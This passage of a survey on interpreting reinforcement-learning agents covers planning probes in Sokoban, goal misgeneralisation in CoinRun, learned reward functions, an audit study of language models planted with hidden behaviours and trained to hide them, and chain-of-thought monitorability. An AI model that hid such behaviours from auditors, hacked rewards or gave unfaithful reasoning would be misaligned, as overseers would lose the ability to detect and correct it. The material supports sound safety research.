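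To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. To change this, they added a probe's weights to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In one set of levels, the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other they were for a box. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated it with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind:

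| Route and weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the untrained ones in every layer. But the untrained probes still succeeded about 30% of the time in most cases, so without this control the effect would have looked larger than it is. The weakest result is for boxes in the first layer, where the trained probes did less than twice as well as the untrained ones.

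Taufeeque and colleagues tested ordinary difficult levels instead of specially built ones, and changed the activations more precisely. Their method makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the probe's weights. If the score is 11 and $\alpha$ is 30, the change adds exactly 19. Adding the weights themselves, as in the previous experiment, raises the score by the same amount however high it already is. The researchers then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match:

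| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, success means that the agent followed any of the alternatives without getting a box obviously stuck. The probe for the next box shows most clearly why a successful probe is not enough. It predicted the agent's behaviour fairly well, but changing what the probe read altered that behaviour only 5.5% of the time.

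The agent's own direction is harder to judge, because interventions on it succeeded more than 90% of the time in one study and 7.1% in the other. Bush and colleagues changed several squares at once, in levels where the agent had to choose between two walking routes. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the agent's current square, at any point in a level, including while it was pushing a box. Their later work suggests that the agent's planned path affects its actions only when it is not pushing a box. If so, the two results are compatible, but neither measures how strongly the concept affects the agent in general.

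### The channels and kernels that extend a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plan without probes. The memory of their Sokoban network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and identified 59 "path channels". In the simplest of these, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in one particular direction. Other path channels combine several directions. The remaining 37 channels include some for the next action and some for object positions.

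To check this division, the researchers repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased the path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. Because the path channels outnumber the others, they also erased a random 37 path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Changing the channels also controlled the agent better than using the earlier probes. For box movements, the success rate was 86.3%, compared with 82.5% for the probes. For agent movements, it was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also given weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but did not carry it.

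Once they knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the kernels between them. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square. The kernels build a plan as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the board activate the path channels near boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen these first pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker kernels carry a path around a corner.
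3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels spread these along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

To reach a target on square 5 of a corridor, a box on square 1 has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In a simplified version of the process, the "right" channel starts with activations at square 1, where the box is, and square 4, next to the target. One extension forward activates square 2 and one extension backward activates square 3, which completes the path. A wall on square 3 would put a negative value there instead, and the backward kernel would carry it to squares 2 and 1 and cancel the path.

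The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the weights. They gave the agent a level with two equally good paths for a box and removed the connections between the competing directions. Both paths then stayed active. In another test, they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which keeps longer paths stable. The agent then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They also found the same kinds of kernel in four other separately trained networks.

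Whether this process counts as search depends on how the agent compares paths. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not do this, partly because they found no representation of each plan's value.

The kernels show that competing paths exist side by side and that the agent chooses one of them, but the activations do not record how long each path is. The agent tends to choose shorter paths because they connect the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Bidirectional search therefore describes well how the paths grow, but less well how the agent chooses between them.

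### Comparing edits with real changes

When researchers edit a network to simulate an object moving or disappearing, they can often make the same change in the environment and compare the results. A large difference means the edit missed part of what the network uses.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes still went to the corner, an example of a goal that generalised wrongly. The researchers looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 whose activations marked the position of the cheese.

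They replaced the activations in these channels with activations recorded in another maze, then checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The replacement changed that action in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

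The researchers then redirected the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to redirect to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure this control, they took the geometric mean of the agent's action probabilities along the path to each chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of locating it.

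*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game where the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. It divided the network's estimate of the agent's chance of success among features in a hidden layer, some of which responded to recognisable objects. This explained some odd estimates. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the feature for coins.

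To check their interpretation of the features, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. The agent then failed at buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed at them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent could evidently still detect many buzzsaws in some other way.

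### When readable features arise

Hilton and colleagues found readable features only in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer identifies objects, whose layout CoinRun randomises in each level. The game's colours and rules vary much less, and the layers that seemed to deal with them were hard to interpret. The researchers therefore proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that a network usually develops readable features for an aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training.

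To test it, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, two for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense. The averages below combine both researchers' scores for both agents:

| Training levels | Features judged readable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

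An agent that has seen only 100 levels can memorise them. One such network seemed to have learned to use irrelevant background objects to predict the number of steps to the end of each level. Such shortcuts do not help with new levels and make little sense to a person. This would explain why readability and performance on new levels rose together.

The evidence is suggestive at best. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. If it is right, training the warehouse robot in many different warehouses would make its features easier to read.

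### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. On its own, the network chooses a move after processing the board once, and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone to find out whether it considers later moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position.

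The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each solution is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply. For each puzzle, they also made a slightly altered board on which Leela's preferred move changed a lot but the weaker network's changed little. Using a method called activation patching, they then ran Leela on the original board, copied in the activations for one square from its run on the altered board, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became.

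The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched each of the other squares, except the one they had altered and the one where the first move would land. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

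Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting the component's link between these two squares, one of about 1.5 million such links, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

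The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers were unsure why the squares involved in the opponent's reply did not matter in the same way.

Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a case where learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network, so finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to predict its move.

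### Size, concepts and labour

The most complete of these explanations is for the Sokoban agent, one of the smallest networks. It has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with 3.5 million for the maze agent and 109 million for Leela's network. Even for the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do. For Leela, researchers know that certain squares and connections matter in certain puzzles, but they are far from a full account of how it chooses a move.

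Sokoban is also unusually convenient to study because the agent's memory matches the board square by square and a plan consists of moves that can be drawn as arrows. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pacman and in a different kind of Sokoban network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) considers the gap between what language-model agents represent and what they use. The possible actions for these agents are much more varied than in Sokoban.

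Probing also requires someone to think of the concept first. Engineers who trained probes for wet floors and urgent parcels would learn nothing about the robot's response to dim lighting. In 2023, Schut and colleagues started with the network instead, looking for concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and teaching them to chess grandmasters. Their method reduces the need to guess what the network has learned, but it can only find concepts that a person can learn.

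All of this takes a lot of skilled work, and Du and Chung (2026) tested how much of it AI could do. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they gave teams of language-model agents the same question about planning and a trained Sokoban agent to examine, but withheld the original findings and turned off web access. Du and Chung divided the earlier study into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 75.8% of them on average. The teams did best at probing, did worse at interventions, and missed the bidirectional planning.

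This result calls for some caution because Chung had worked on the original study and a language model did most of the grading, although a blinded expert largely agreed with its grades. The original paper came out in 2025, so it may also have been in the models' training data. But recall seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because simpler research systems using the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

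The teams also chose many questions of their own. Du and Chung asked one of the original study's authors to rate the 24 proposals that did not overlap with its findings, and the author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. Most focused on minor details that would have revealed little about how the agent plans.

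## Inspecting learned rewards, values and world models

Besides a policy, many agents have a value network that estimates the return from each state, and some have a world model. An agent whose reward came from people's judgements also has a reward model. The reward seems a good place to look first, because a goal can be simpler than the means of reaching it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, illustrate this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict where the trip will end without being able to predict any of the turns.

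### When different rewards lead to the same behaviour

Two reward functions can look quite different and still lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds a reward that depends on how this number changes at each step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ as equivalent if, for some $\lambda > 0$ and some $\Phi$,

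$$R_B(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \lambda R_A(s,a,s')$$

Over an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted shaping terms cancel except for $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term approaches zero as the episode gets longer, and the agent cannot change the second because it depends only on the starting state.

To compare two rewards without being misled by such changes, Gleave and colleagues propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance:

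1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is a collection of steps $(s,a,s')$ on which to compare the rewards.
2. Convert each reward to a canonical form that removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

3. Calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen steps.
4. Convert it to a distance between 0 and 1:

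$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In the second step, $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently at random, so the bracket contains only averages. The correlation does not depend on scale, so $\lambda$ does not affect it.

Suppose the warehouse robot has only two positions, the shelves and the delivery door, and can move or stay at each step, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Reward 1 gives a point for each trip from the shelves to the door. Reward 2 doubles Reward 1 and adds shaping, with a potential of 0 at the shelves and 4 at the door. Reward 3 gives a point for every step that ends at the door, including steps spent waiting there. With all four steps equally likely, the results are:

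| Step | Reward 1 | Canonical 1 | Reward 2 | Canonical 2 | Reward 3 | Canonical 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at shelves | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shelves to door | 1 | 0.375 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Door to shelves | 0 | 0.125 | −4 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at door | 0 | −0.125 | −2 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

For example, under Reward 1 the average reward is 0.5 for steps from the shelves, 0 for steps from the door, and 0.25 across all four steps. The canonical reward for going from the shelves to the door is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

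Rewards 1 and 3 differ in only one row, but their correlation is 0.447 and their distance is 0.53. Rewards 1 and 2 differ in three rows, but their canonical forms are proportional, so their distance is 0. These distances agree with the best policies, which are to go back and forth with parcels under Rewards 1 and 2 and to park at the door under Reward 3.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance limits the regret, which is the return lost by optimising the wrong reward:

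$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound guarantees that the regret approaches 0 as the distance does, even in an environment with different dynamics, but it can be very loose. For Rewards 1 and 3, the bound is more than 30, while the robot's actual loss is at most 0.67.

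The distance was a better guide in an experiment where a point had to move around a wall to a goal. Two learned rewards with distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one produced agents that scored −5.47 and −5.57, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, produced agents that scored −27.3 and −30.7. With the wall moved, new agents trained on the first two rewards still did well, and those trained on the other two still did badly.

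Gleave and colleagues then designed a reward to expose a weakness in their own method. It matched the true reward except at a "mirage" far from the goal, where it was higher than at the goal. The measured distance between the two rewards was 0.017 on steps from a randomly moving agent and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, because both rarely or never reached the mirage. It rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze. An agent trained on this reward scored −30.4. A small distance is therefore evidence that two rewards are similar only on the kinds of steps used to measure it.

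The averages in the canonical form pair states at random, so they include steps that cannot happen, such as the robot jumping between distant aisles. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that including them means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

### Learned rewards that follow the wrong feature

EPIC is most useful when a true reward is available for comparison. But developers learn a reward from people because they can't write it down, so Michaud and colleagues looked for ways to inspect a learned reward without a true one. They trained networks on an expert's play in simple games to predict the reward, with the correct reward as the label. This is much easier than learning from inconsistent human judgements, but the networks still picked up strange rules.

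In one grid world, a goal block appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The reward network received pictures of the grid before and after each move. Its saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the second picture, although applying the true rule requires locating the goal in the first. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This shortcut works in training because the block disappears from view when the agent covers it.

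They tested the guess with altered pictures. When they erased the goal, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goal blocks, the output was negative.

Michaud and colleagues then trained agents with this reward in a grid that always had two goals. The reward network's outputs were wrong almost everywhere, but the agents earned nearly as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for other moves, so reaching a goal was still the best option. They expected the shortcut to fail badly in a grid with an object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it, because the learned reward would send the agent to that object. They inferred this from the rule and did not test it.

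In Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display. The display changes at the same time as the reward, so the network only needed to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the score changes one step after the reward, and the network followed the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but did not change the Breakout predictions.

It would be natural to conclude that the Breakout reward is the better one to train on, but the agents' scores do not support this:

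| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

With the score hidden, the Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward reached 58% of its counterpart's score, and the Breakout agent reached 35%. A saliency map treats every change in the output as equally important. But multiplying all the rewards by ten makes no difference to a policy, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can change its behaviour completely. Someone who audits a reward with saliency maps will therefore find real faults along with many that have no effect on behaviour.

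### The words that language-model reward models prefer

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices of the better of two responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) inspected ten openly available reward models by exhaustive search. Each model scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text, and the models' vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

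The models ranked words differently. Their average scores also differed, from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another, but this matters little because shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change the preferences. One small model gave its top score to "LOVE" and also scored "wonder", "hope" and the obscure word "sonder" highly. Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mainly in responses that people had rejected as harmful, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

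The models also tended to prefer common words. More frequent words scored higher in eight of the ten models on the "greatest" question, and in five after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. A reward model is meant to judge quality, so this preference may be left over from the language model it is based on. The models also did not treat "best" and "worst" as opposites, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions.

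Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" highest, but one ranked "Sports bra" highest. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it about 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 200th among people and about 6,600th among the models.

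The site's users do not represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models did not. One-word answers are also unlike the full responses that these models usually score, so some of the odd rankings may have little effect on training. But a search for longer answers suggests that the problem isn't limited to single words. Christian and colleagues swapped tokens to raise the score and found high-scoring strings that were barely grammatical. One included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68, while the same model gave "LOVE" 4.56 as an answer to the earlier question. If training pushed a language model far enough towards such strings, the result would be reward hacking. The researchers did not train a language model to see whether this happens, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model's output close to what it originally produced.

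### A world model made for one policy

A supervisor might hope to use an agent's world model to ask what would happen under a different policy. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), shows why this is risky. It has a learned model made of three functions:

$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1},a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

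The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a list of numbers $z^0$. For each imagined action $a^k$, $g$ predicts the reward and the next list, and $f$ predicts action probabilities $p^k$ and a value $v^k$. Training compares these predictions with what happened, but does not include predicting the next screen, so the lists need not resemble the game in any way a person could check.

This design is based on value equivalence, the idea that a model need only get the rewards and values right. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model achieves even that. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout), then compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

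For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions one or a few steps ahead were very accurate, and the errors grew with the number of steps. He and colleagues then ranked every possible series of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found that the model's errors were larger for less likely series. When they used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later and better policies, the errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks.

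This happens because MuZero learns its model from the actions it has taken, so nothing corrects its predictions for actions it avoids. If the warehouse robot had such a model and nearly always took the long route, the model could predict the time and reward of a long-route delivery very well. But a manager who used it to judge a second robot that prefers the short route would be relying on predictions that had barely been tested against experience. The Q-values of rarely chosen actions have the same weakness, but a model's errors add up over every step of the imagined route.

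MuZero plays well in spite of this because of how it searches. At each point in an imagined game, it explores the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a|z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

where $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, $c$ is about 1.25, and $\pi$ is the policy network's probability for the action. After 100 trials of other actions, an untried action gets a bonus of about 6.3 if its probability is 0.5 and about 0.13 if it is 0.01. The search thus stays mostly with familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

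When He and colleagues gave all actions equal probability in this formula, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than search with the true rules. They deliberately made these tests harder than normal play by also replacing the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. They warn against extending the results to world models that learn to predict observations, which receive more information in training. The same check would still work on those models, since anyone with access to the environment can try unlikely actions and compare the predictions with the results.

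### What the coin experiment says about goals

Even with a correct reward and a competent agent, it may be unclear what the agent has learned to pursue. One way to infer a goal from behaviour is Bayes' rule:

$$p(R\,|\,\tau) \propto p(\tau\,|\,R)\,p(R)$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded behaviour, and $p(R)$ is the prior probability that the agent pursues reward $R$. If two rewards make the recordings equally likely, the recordings are not evidence for one over the other, however many recordings there are. This is harmless for pairs like Rewards 1 and 2 above, which lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Other pairs lead to the same behaviour only in the situations that the agent has met. For example, an agent that prefers state A to B and B to C will go to A, and so will one that prefers A to C and C to B, but if A is closed off, the first will go to B and the second to C.

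The platform game CoinRun contains an ambiguity of this kind. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with new levels. In the original game, the coin was always at the far right, so fetching the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from reward hacking because here the reward function was correct and the agents scored badly on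 it.

Suppose that when the coin is placed away from the end of a level, an agent that wants the coin would run past it 5% of the time, and an agent that wants to reach the end would do so 90% of the time. Seeing the agent run past the coin once then multiplies the odds that it wants to reach the end, rather than get the coin, by 18. A thousand ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, would not change these odds, because both agents would behave the same way.

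The agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But developers have to know which feature to vary, and CoinRun's levels were already diverse in almost every other respect.

The agent might have been running to the right, or it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which was also there every time. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

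They also inspected the agent's value network, which is used in training to judge the policy's actions. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall and fell once it had gone through, but the agent kept running. The policy and the value network had learned different proxies for the same reward, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the value network would have wrongly concluded that it was to reach the wall.

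The ambiguity can also involve features other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't determine whether colour or shape should count, so a person could reasonably have expected either choice. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, though it could use only half.

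### Searching for behaviours that researchers planted

Researchers can't check an inspector's answer about the CoinRun agent's real goal because they have no record of that goal. They can avoid this problem by planting something for the inspector to find, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with language models, training 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country.

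Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into others with 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. The second method was inspired by *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Marks and colleagues. At first, many models described their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to. One form of this training used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did.

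The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and use one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a separate model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of target and tool 16 times:

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
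| Continuations of plain text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| The target's guesses at the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the auditor supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools did better than conversation only when they used the helper model. The testing tool's effect varied widely between behaviours, which its average doesn't show. With the tool, the auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using conversation alone, but its successes with a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

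Tools that read or change the target's activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had been trained on documents and then only on examples of discreet answers. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for these targets, but hardly changed for models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools produced good evidence when the researchers assessed their output separately, but did not help the auditor. The auditor used these tools too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools, so their low scores here partly reflect the limits of the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5.

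The success rates are generous in that one correct guess in ten counts as success. An auditor of a real model would have to work out which guess to believe, and the model might have no hidden behaviour at all. The planted behaviours also came from training on examples and documents, not from a reward that the model had learned to pursue in an unintended way. This difference could matter a great deal, because success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. With the best tool, the auditor found the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations and then penalised for revealing answers, most of the tool's advantage over plain conversation disappeared.

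## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: reading their reasoning and transcripts

Many language models write out reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The game-playing agents produced nothing like it. The chain of thought seems to offer directly what saliency maps, surrogates and probes provide only after a lot of work, but it comes from the same network and training as the rest of the model's output, so a supervisor still has to check how well it reflects what the network does.

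### Text as state, tokens as actions

For a language model, the state is the text so far, which includes the instructions, everything the model has written and any results from tools. An action is the choice of the next token. Some series of tokens form a tool call, such as a command to run a program, and the result of the call then joins the text. The policy gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so the probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is

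$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th.

The reward often comes only at the end. For a programming task, the training system runs the code against a set of tests. For a maths problem, it compares the answer with a known one, and for an essay it asks a reward model or another language model for a grade. In its simplest form, the learning rule then moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

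$$G\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

where $G$ is the return. Practical algorithms such as PPO refine this, but the main point survives the refinements. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of code, and the code passes. The same $G$ multiplies all 2,200 terms, so training makes the reasoning more likely along with the code, although the tests never looked at it. The reasoning has to help the code pass, or at least not get in the way. It doesn't have to be a true account of how the network arrived at the code.

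Summaries of game agents relied on Q-values to rank the moments of a run by state importance. A language model trained by reinforcement learning has no list of Q-values, so researchers cannot rank moments this way. The supervisor has to find the important moments by reading the text, and a single run can contain millions of tokens.

### Why the text might be informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for relying on this text and for protecting it. Its co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations that rarely publish together. The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard enough task it has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. Even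 on easier tasks, models tend to write down relevant considerations, perhaps because they learned to write from people.

Reading a model's reasoning is a more reliable way to supervise it when the model has to write out its steps to complete the task, because a model that left them out would fail. A model that merely tends to write out its reasoning could stop doing so without performing any worse.

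Researchers needed probes and interventions to find the Sokoban agents' plans. If a language model solved the same puzzles in writing, anyone could read the routes it considered and rejected.

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning fragile. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that it could be lost through changes to the rewards in reinforcement learning or through new architectures that reason in activations instead of words. Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well a reader of a model's reasoning and actions can detect properties of its behaviour, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release a model.

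### Whether the reasoning matches the answer

An older line of research concerns whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness resembles the fidelity of a surrogate policy but is harder to measure. Nobody can read the internal process to compare it with the text, so researchers have to look for inconsistencies in behaviour.

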